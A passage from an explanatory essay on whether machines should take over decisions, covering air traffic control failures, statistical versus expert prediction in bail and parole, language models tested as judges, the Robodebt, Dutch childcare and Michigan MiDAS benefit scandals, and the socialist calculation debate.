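The old wiring failed two months later. On 13 November, a technician was installing a router at a remote FAA site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where an earlier attempt had failed in October. A flaw in a fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring properly, but the technician forced the installation through. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that this flooded the network with messages, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres.

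The FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the fault. The fault was one of several large technology failures that week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies involved found no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack. Officials said they would check whether SMART had played a part, but SMART only sends recommendations to the centres, according to *Flights halted at airports across US* (Funk, 2026). Bedford's later explanation concerned the router and the fibre line.

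Even with people in charge, the system still depended on machines, because controllers cannot separate aircraft that they cannot reliably see or talk to. A computer doing their job from the same buildings would have lost the same radar and radio links, so the failure does not show that people are better at the task. TCAS, by contrast, needs no ground network because it works directly between aircraft.

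Aircraft still at the gate could safely stay there, but about 3,500 others were already in the air, and controllers kept handling them. Sunny K S (2026) reports in *Why the FAA Ordered the Biggest US Ground Stop Since 9/11* that by early evening 670 flights had returned to their departure airports and 157 had landed at other airports. Michael McCormick, a former FAA manager, called the fault a "rolling outage", which could hit one centre, clear up and then hit another. Pilots could also talk to nearby aircraft by radio, and many had satellite phones.

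Bedford said, "I take full responsibility for it." According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker said its device had worked as the installer configured it. Congress could question a named official within three weeks, even though the companies still disagreed about the technical cause.

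### The ironies of automation

Relying on people as the fallback creates its own problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

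People are poorly suited to both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that when little happens on a display, even a motivated person cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks the mental picture they would have built up by being in control. She noted that process plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn what the plant was doing. An air traffic controller does not have that long when two jets are converging. Skills also fade without practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people step in least often.

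Later evidence supports her in part. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Similar losses may occur in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

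Controllers were a usable fallback in November partly because they direct traffic every day. If software gave all the routine instructions, they would have to practise in simulators, which can only reproduce failures that somebody has thought of. Even a perfectly trained controller could not take over from failed software if, for example, one person can handle 15 aircraft and the software had allowed 30 into the same airspace. Air Space Intelligence hopes that SMART will make room for more traffic, so the limit on what one person can handle could matter well before anyone removes the controllers.

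### Conditions for a full handover

It is safest to leave individual decisions entirely to a machine when the environment is closed, a safe fallback exists and unforeseen situations are rare. A metro line nearly meets all three conditions. TCAS operates in open sky, but its decision is almost as contained because it only has to move aircraft apart vertically for less than a minute before pilots and controllers resume their normal work. Air traffic control as a whole has to deal with storms, sick passengers, failing equipment and pilots who change their minds, often with no option to stop.

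These conditions describe when a handover is easy to justify, but they do not rule out a machine that can improvise. AI systems have become much better at unfamiliar problems, but it is hard to show that one is good enough. Waymo could build its record from dozens of minor crashes, but no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Matching that record for years would not prove that a machine controller was as safe. Engineers can run the machine alongside human controllers and compare their choices, though this would produce few examples of the rare emergencies that matter most.

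It may be easier to change the airspace than to build a machine that can handle everything in it. In 2024 the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace near Dallas, using software that shares planned routes to keep them apart. The drones carry no passengers and fly low, away from most other aircraft. Extending this arrangement to airliners would probably mean keeping out private pilots and older aircraft without the right equipment. Software could estimate how many delays that would prevent, but governments would still have to decide whether the benefit to airline passengers justified excluding other airspace users.

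## Do algorithms decide individual cases better than judges and officials?

A judge who sets bail and an official who assesses a benefit claim both apply general rules to a particular person. They usually have more time than an air traffic controller, and a court can often reverse their decisions on appeal. Their mistakes are harder to see, though. Radar shows when two aircraft come too close, but if a judge needlessly jails a defendant until trial, the defendant never gets the chance to show that he would have come back.

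### Statistics against expert judgement

Researchers have compared experts with formulas for about a century. The classic work is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. He asked whether an expert or a formula predicts better when both have the same information about a person and only a few outcomes are possible, as when predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend if released.

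*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found, which dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess collected the records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, scored each man 0 or 1 on each, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

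Two prison psychiatrists had assessed the same men. When they expected a man to comply with his parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for Burgess's tally. When they expected a violation, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the tally. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

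Later studies mostly had similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Recht, experts were substantially better in fewer than 6 per cent. In many of the remaining studies the two did about equally well, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper to run.

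Recht argues that the scoring method almost guarantees this result. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. The best single forecast is that none will, which is right 70 times. An expert who predicts that ten of them will reoffend improves on that score only if more than five of the ten do, and the files contain nothing to help the expert choose.

An expert may know something that is not in the file. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A formula that doesn't account for broken legs will wrongly predict that the professor will go this Friday. Meehl accepted this, but replied that experts who are good at spotting such exceptions should be more accurate than formulas on average, and they seldom are, presumably because they also see exceptions where there are none.

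The psychologist Gordon Allport made a more basic objection. Even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, this particular delinquent does not have an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because the causes at work in his own life will determine whether he does. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered arguments of this kind by saying that if every patient were unique, a doctor's past experience would be useless too. A government that has to choose one procedure for thousands of cases has good reason to prefer the one with fewer errors on average, but a defendant whose case includes a rare, decisive fact that the procedure leaves out can reasonably want someone to hear about it.

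Not every formula predicts well. American courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, for more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses over 130 undisclosed variables but predicts no more accurately than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### The New York bail study

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The decision depends heavily on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. At the time of the best-known study, New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

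Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, obtained records of about 750,000 bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of the cases to predict who would miss court, using the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They then tested it on other cases. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

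In one simulation, the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges had but chose them by predicted risk, and crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent. The algorithm could instead have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but every other category the economists examined, including violent crime, also fell.

These results are harder to establish than they seem, because only released defendants can miss court. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so researchers cannot directly check an algorithm's recommendation to release them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have jailed someone for a reason the records leave out, such as threatening behaviour in the courtroom.

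Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten that the algorithm rates as the highest risk, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. The outcomes are known because everyone in both groups was released. The algorithm's group committed fewer offences, so the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing which ten extra defendants to jail.

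This check can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did, because no one knows what the people that judge jailed would have done if released. The figures of 24.7 and 41.9 per cent come from simulating the whole caseload, so they still depend on estimated outcomes for people whom judges jailed. The problem of unknown outcomes affects any system that researchers test on the records of the decision-makers it might replace, and *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods for dealing with it.

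Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence in particular or avoiding racial disparities. That would mean they had a different U (ranking of outcomes) rather than a worse P (prediction). The researchers found that the algorithm could improve on the judges by those measures too, which makes this explanation less likely. But the study was a simulation, and the gain could shrink if judges kept the final say. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

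### Why accuracy does not settle fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

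Both statements were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they had to be, given that 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants in the data reoffended. Her argument uses four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
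- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate or false-alarm rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high risk.

They are linked by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score is equally reliable for two groups in two ways: the same share of the people it flags have the predicted outcome, and it misses the same share of those who have it. If the outcome is more common in one group, the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged has to differ. For example, the outcome might occur in 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. If 80 per cent of the people flagged in each group have the outcome, and the score misses 20 per cent of those who have it, then it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the outcome in the first group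 (20 per cent) and 40 of the 800 in the second (5 per cent).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate (FPR) | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high risk as a similar person in group B, although a high-risk label is right equally often in both groups. The designers could change the score so that, in each group, it wrongly labelled 20 per cent of people who would not reoffend and still caught 80 per cent of reoffenders. A high-risk label would then be right 80 per cent of the time in group A but 50 per cent of the time in group B, where the score would label 160 people high risk correctly and 160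 wrongly.

This conflict is unavoidable unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. It follows from arithmetic that holds for any way of sorting people into high and low risk, so it applies to human judges too, although hardly anyone has the figures for them.

Choosing which rate to equalise is a value judgement about whose harm from mistakes matters more, and it depends partly on how officials use the label. If a high-risk label means jail, false alarms do serious harm. Some American probation services instead use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, and there the people whom the score misses may be the worse off. The base rates are also open to dispute, because courts record arrests and convictions rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, that group's recorded rate will be higher even if its members offend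 no more often.

Accuracy and fairness do not always conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities compared with the judges, whose decisions were poor enough to allow improvement on both. People still had to decide which disparities to measure.

### Language models as judges

Risk scores predict behaviour, but judges still have to interpret the law. Language models can read the arguments in a case, reach a verdict and write an opinion, so researchers have begun giving them cases that human judges decided in earlier experiments.

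*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026; first circulated in January 2025) used an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer convicted of helping another army that committed atrocities argued that he had not specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Thirty-one American federal judges had already decided the appeal in an experiment by other researchers. Some of them read a precedent that required specific direction, which favoured the officer, and the others read one that did not. In some versions of the case the officer regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, and in others he showed no remorse and publicly mocked the tribunal. The precedent was relevant to the legal question, but the experimenters regarded his character as irrelevant.

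OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the work began, decided each of the four versions 25 times. It followed precedent and largely ignored how sympathetic the officer was, while the judges did the opposite. The gap was widest when the officer was sympathetic but precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Law students in another version of the experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

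None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so an appeal court could not have detected its effect from those reasons. Three of the 31 judges also gave reasons that contradicted their verdict, which GPT-4o never did, perhaps because the judges had only an hour to decide. When Posner and Saran prompted the model to take sympathy into account, it often mentioned the officer's good deeds but treated them as irrelevant.

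The sample of judges was small, and GPT-4o used summaries of the trial judgment and precedent because the full documents were too long for it. Running one model 25 times is more like asking one judge the same question repeatedly than polling 25 judges.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case, which 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. A passenger suffered severe injuries in a car crash, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. The case was in either a Wyoming court, which had to apply the law of the state where the crash happened, or a South Dakota court, which had to use the law of whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took that to be the state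 where driver and passenger both lived.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party, but the judges seemed to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent.

Some of those departures may not have been mistakes. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard is loose enough to let a judge choose the other state's law, perhaps to avoid leaving a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. Wyoming's rule gives judges no such freedom, but only about a third of the judges in the Wyoming version followed it when the crash happened in Kansas and the passenger was the more sympathetic party.

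Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, but GPT-4.1 did so in only half its runs. It always applied the law of the state where both people lived, regardless of which state's court was hearing the case, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. If Wyoming's courts had relied on it, they would have decided every case of this kind wrongly, much as one faulty update affected all of Waymo's cars.

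Sentencing gives judges more discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was. The study treats this closeness as a sign of accuracy, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. Consistency is valuable to defendants, whose sentences would otherwise depend on which judge they got. But a program that printed the judges' average sentence would score perfectly on closeness to that average, even if the average was far too harsh.

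Legal theorists have long disagreed about whether strictly following precedent makes someone a better judge. Formalists think judges should apply the law as written. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness and consequences, and some believe the law works better because they do. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He added that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. His own experiments suggest the same is true of judges.

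A legislature that wants judges to show mercy could write it into the law, and a model that follows the law would presumably apply it, but mercy is often useful in cases nobody foresaw when writing the law. Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes. He thinks AI could take over whole decisions sooner in private arbitration, where companies already offer it.

### Robodebt

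The experiments tested systems on complete case files researchers had prepared. Governments have used much simpler programs on real people, with incomplete records. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded the following year, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It compared the income claimants had reported each fortnight with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office.

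Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the second half. She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefit. Her employer's yearly report showed 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. The program would divide this total by the 26 fortnights in the year and assume that she had earned A$1,000 in each of them, including those when she was on benefit. If every dollar of earnings reduced the benefit by 50 cents, a simplified version of the real rules, she would appear to have been overpaid by A$500 for each fortnight on benefit. The government would bill her for 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although she owed nothing.

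Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this does not cancel the error, because she was not claiming benefit then, so there was no payment to recalculate. The method is accurate for someone with steady earnings all year. Many people on benefits have casual jobs or move in and out of work, so the program was least reliable for the people it was most likely to check.

Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually also looked for better evidence, such as payroll records from employers. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips from several years earlier. If they could not, the averaged figure generally stood. The government had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but at the scheme's peak it sent about 20,000 letters a week.

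Australian law required the government to calculate benefits from what people actually earned in each fortnight. Before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging did not meet this requirement. From 2017, tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaged debts. The department did not appeal, so the rulings set no binding precedent, and it kept issuing such debts to other people. It conceded that averaging did not meet the requirement only in November 2019, when a claimant, Deanna Amato, took it to the Federal Court.

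In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission that reported in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

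### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and later checked whether parents had been entitled to it. Until 2019 it interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove they had paid all of their own share of the childcare bill might have to repay the full amount, even if only a few hundred euros were in doubt. Officials often labelled such parents fraudsters and refused them a repayment plan, and many lost their homes or jobs.

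From 2013, a computer model helped to choose whom to investigate by scoring applications for the risk of error. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why a score was high. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

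People caused much of the harm without using the model. Investigators stopped payments to hundreds of parents at a time because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years before changing its position in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the following month.

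The Dutch authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000, though many have waited years for full compensation. An overall error rate would be of little use here, because an official could apply the rule exactly as the tax authority understood it and still ruin a family over a missing receipt.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan let a program decide that people had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began checking unemployment claims in October 2013. When a claimant's records did not match their employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within about ten days, it could record the claim as fraudulent. Claimants then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state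 could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

Some mismatches came from an error like Robodebt's. According to claimants' lawyers, MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for one month and claimed benefits for the next two appeared to have hidden their income.

The state later reviewed the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. Having staff involved was therefore not enough to make the findings reliable. It may not account for the lower error rate either, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

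Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that claimants could also sue for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, some of whom had already gone bankrupt.

### Separating the faults

"The algorithm got it wrong" describes all three scandals badly, because each combined several faults that have different remedies.

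| | Robodebt | Dutch affair | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Treated average income as actual income | Demanded full repayment for small errors | Treated a mismatch or an unanswered letter as fraud |
| Data | Yearly totals instead of fortnightly earnings | Nationality as a sign of risk | Earnings spread over three months |
| Scale | About 433,000 people | More than 40,000 parents | About 40,000 automatic findings |
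| Review | Claimants had to disprove the debt | Courts upheld the rule until 2019 | No person checked the automatic findings |

A more accurate computer would not have fixed a bad rule. Robodebt's program divided by 26 correctly every time, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same false debts. Dutch officials enforced the all-or-nothing rule largely by hand. GPT-5 or a similar model might have detected that averaging conflicted with Australian law, but the government's own lawyers had already noticed the conflict.

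Even a good rule can produce wrong decisions when the data are poor. An annual total does not show how much someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the program would have had to obtain payslips or leave the case alone. Fraud is even harder to establish, because it depends on whether the claimant meant to deceive, and Michigan's wage records contained no information about intent.

Automation made the most difference by increasing the number of cases. The Australian government went from 20,000 investigations a year to 20,000 letters a week, about fifty times as many. Even at the same error rate, there would have been about fifty times as many mistakes, and the call centres and tribunals that dealt with complaints did not grow to match.

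Removing review allowed the errors to continue. Whether a human check would have stopped them depends on how well reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, but in Michigan there was often nobody checking. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws a comparison with American administrative law. Judges seldom know as much as the agencies they supervise, so they check that an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than reasons it made up afterwards. A court could review a program's decisions in the same way. If the debt notice had explained the averaging, the woman in the example would have had what she needed to challenge it.

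### Officials make mistakes too

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that these scandals should be compared with the decisions officials make without computers, which are often bad. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted 5 per cent of asylum claims by Colombians, while another granted 88 per cent. A refugee sent back because of which judge heard the case may be worse off than someone with a false debt.

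Officials can also repeat one error on a large scale. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2023 that, from 2003 to 2020, staff at Australia's benefits agency had used a method with no legal basis to divide up payslips that covered more than one benefit period. This practice lasted four times as long as Robodebt and affected many more debts. Staff who follow the same rules can spread a mistake almost as well as shared software can, which supports Wiener's view of government offices as machines made of people.

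Automated errors are easier to trace than human ones, and Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for debts based on averaging and refund them. Court records don't show which defendants a judge jailed because of a bad mood. But governments were slow to use this advantage. Robodebt ran for more than two years after tribunal members began to rule against it, because the people in charge did not want to stop it.

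The answer therefore depends on the kind of decision. The evidence favours algorithms over the average judge for predicting who will miss court, provided that someone has decided what counts as a fair distribution of errors and the defendant can point out what the file leaves out. The best language models already apply clear legal rules to agreed facts better than federal judges working under time pressure. Neither result covers disputes about the facts themselves, where a court has to decide whether to believe a witness.

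Calculating a benefit from reliable earnings records is the easiest of these decisions to automate fully. Since Robodebt ended, Australia has begun to fill in claimants' fortnightly reports with their employers' payroll data. The computer now has the earnings for the right fortnight, and the claimant can correct them before the agency works out the payment.

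## Could computers plan an economy?

Planning an economy requires many more decisions than calculating one person's benefit, which takes a few figures and a rule. A planner must decide how much steel, bread and childcare to produce, who produces them and what resources they use. In most countries, nobody makes these decisions for the whole economy. Millions of buyers and sellers make them separately in response to prices. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner could make them instead, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate.

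### Prices and knowledge

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not compare different uses of the same resources. People in a socialist state could still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods would have prices of a sort. But the state would own every mine and machine, so these would never be traded and would have no price. His example was a new railway, which makes transport cheaper but uses up labour, iron and coal. Planners could list these in hours and tonnes, but without a common unit they could not tell whether the railway would save more than it used up.

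Some socialists proposed hours of labour as the unit for economic calculation. Mises replied with an example of two products. One needs eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, and the other needs nine hours and one unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to produce, so both products count as ten hours of labour, even though the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

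In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that planners could find prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that a computer could solve the equations of supply and demand "in less than a second", and he called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". But he allowed that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he expected socialist countries to keep their markets for consumer goods. He thought computers would be most useful for planning long-term investment, because current prices are a poor guide to conditions in twenty years.

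By then Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, had argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the planner's main difficulty is obtaining the data. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle today. Official statistics lose such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people benefit from knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and people use less of it without needing to know why the price rose.

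Two later ideas strengthened the argument. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi drew attention to "tacit" knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek argued that competition reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know. For example, opening a Korean restaurant may be the only way for a cook to find out whether a town wants one, so a planner could not collect that fact beforehand.

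### A plan for two goods

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method, now called linear programming, for finding the mix of goods with the highest total value that can be made from the available inputs. The planner chooses y to maximise v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x, where y lists the quantity of each good, v the value of each unit, C the inputs each unit needs and x the inputs available.

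Suppose an economy makes only blankets and coats:

| | Wool (kg) | Labour (hours) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blanket | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| One coat | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Available | 100 | 150 | |

With b blankets and c coats, the planner maximises 4b + 7c, subject to 2b + c ≤ 100 for wool and b + 3c ≤ 150 for labour. In a linear problem, at least one best plan lies at a corner of the range of possible plans, so the planner only has to compare the corners. If it makes only blankets, the wool runs out after 50, worth 200. If it makes only coats, the labour runs out after 50, worth 350. To use up both inputs, the planner solves 2b + c = 100 and b + 3c = 150, which gives 30 blankets and 40 coats, worth 30 × 4 + 40 × 7 = 400, the highest value possible.

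The same calculation gives a value to each input. One more kilogram of wool would raise the best total to 401, and one more hour of labour would raise it to 402. Economists call these increases, 1 and 2, shadow prices. A planner who could save an hour of labour by using an extra kilogram of wool should do so. This is a small version of Mises's railway decision, made without anyone buying or selling wool. Kantorovich's method therefore answers Mises logically, provided the planner already knows every number in the table. Hayek accepted the logic but denied that any planner could know the numbers.

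### The cost of calculating

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked how long the calculation would take for a real economy. For the fastest methods known to him, the guaranteed number of steps grows in proportion to:

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the permitted error. If m grows in proportion to n, the computing time grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

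The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A desktop computer in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to count the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables, and even on Shalizi's assumption, computing a single plan would take about a thousand years.

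Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because the permitted error affects computing time only logarithmically. Allowing an error of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent would cut the thousand years to five hundred.

Faster computing could help much more. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Better algorithms and faster machines had together made solving it about 43 million times faster. Another speedup of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about 12 minutes. But even with that speedup, one plan for a million places instead of a thousand would take more than 700,000 years.

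Many real costs are also not linear. An airline pays for fuel and crew even if the plane is nearly empty, and no general method efficiently solves large problems with such fixed costs. Markets do not reach the best outcome in these cases either, so a planner would only have to match them. The planner could try splitting the economy into smaller problems and ignoring most of the links between them. Shalizi points out that the computer working on each problem would then resemble a firm, and that the computers would need something like prices to coordinate their plans.

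The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued since around 1990 that computers can already handle detailed planning. Most products need only a few direct inputs, so a table of the inputs for every product consists mainly of zeros. A program can work through such a table by repeated approximation, in time roughly proportional to the number of goods. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that Cockshott's 1990 paper solves an easier problem than finding the best plan. Given a target of 30 blankets and 40 coats, the program would correctly calculate that making them takes 100 kilograms of wool and 150 hours of labour. It would not calculate that 30 and 40 are the best numbers, or choose between two ways of making a coat. Cockshott later stated the full problem but, according to Shalizi, did not address how much harder it is.

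### False reports and disputed goals

Even a fast computer can be given false data. Soviet factory managers had good reason to understate what they could produce, because a low target was easier to meet. If the coat workshop claims that a coat takes four hours instead of three, a program that calculates correctly will still produce a plan for about 36 blankets and 29 coats, worth 343 instead of 400, and the workshop will get about 29 hours of labour that it does not need.

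Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for lying, but economists have designed rules that give people a reason to be honest in some settings. In one type of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives auctions and elections as cases where many people hold the information and one body does the calculation. A central decision-maker therefore does not need to have all the knowledge at the start. But such rules work only under particular conditions, bidders can collude, and people cannot report knowledge they cannot put into words.

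AI could check a factory's reports against its electricity use, deliveries and satellite images. It would be harder to tell how much the factory could have produced if its manager had tried. The manager could also use AI to write a more convincing report.

Someone also has to choose the values in the table. If a coat counted for 15 instead of 7, the best plan would be 50 coats and no blankets, with half the wool left over. A national plan needs a value for every product in every place. Citizens could vote on a summary, but Shalizi notes that officials would have to fill in the rest, which also involves value judgements. Markets weight people's wishes too, by how much money each person can spend, so something a rich person wants on a whim can count for more than something a poor person needs.

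AI could use people's past choices to estimate how much each of them wants a coat. But deciding how much one person's coat should count against another's blanket means combining conflicting values, and faster calculation does not settle how to do that. Better AI therefore helps most with computing the plan, somewhat with getting truthful information, and least with choosing the objective.

### What Chile built

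Enthusiasts often describe Chile's Project Cybersyn as an early attempt to run an economy by computer. In 1971 the socialist government of Salvador Allende hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help manage newly nationalised industries. His team used telex machines, a kind of networked typewriter, to send production figures from factories to the capital. Software on a mainframe alerted managers to unusual changes, and the managers decided what to do. If a factory did not solve a problem in time, the alert went to officials higher up.

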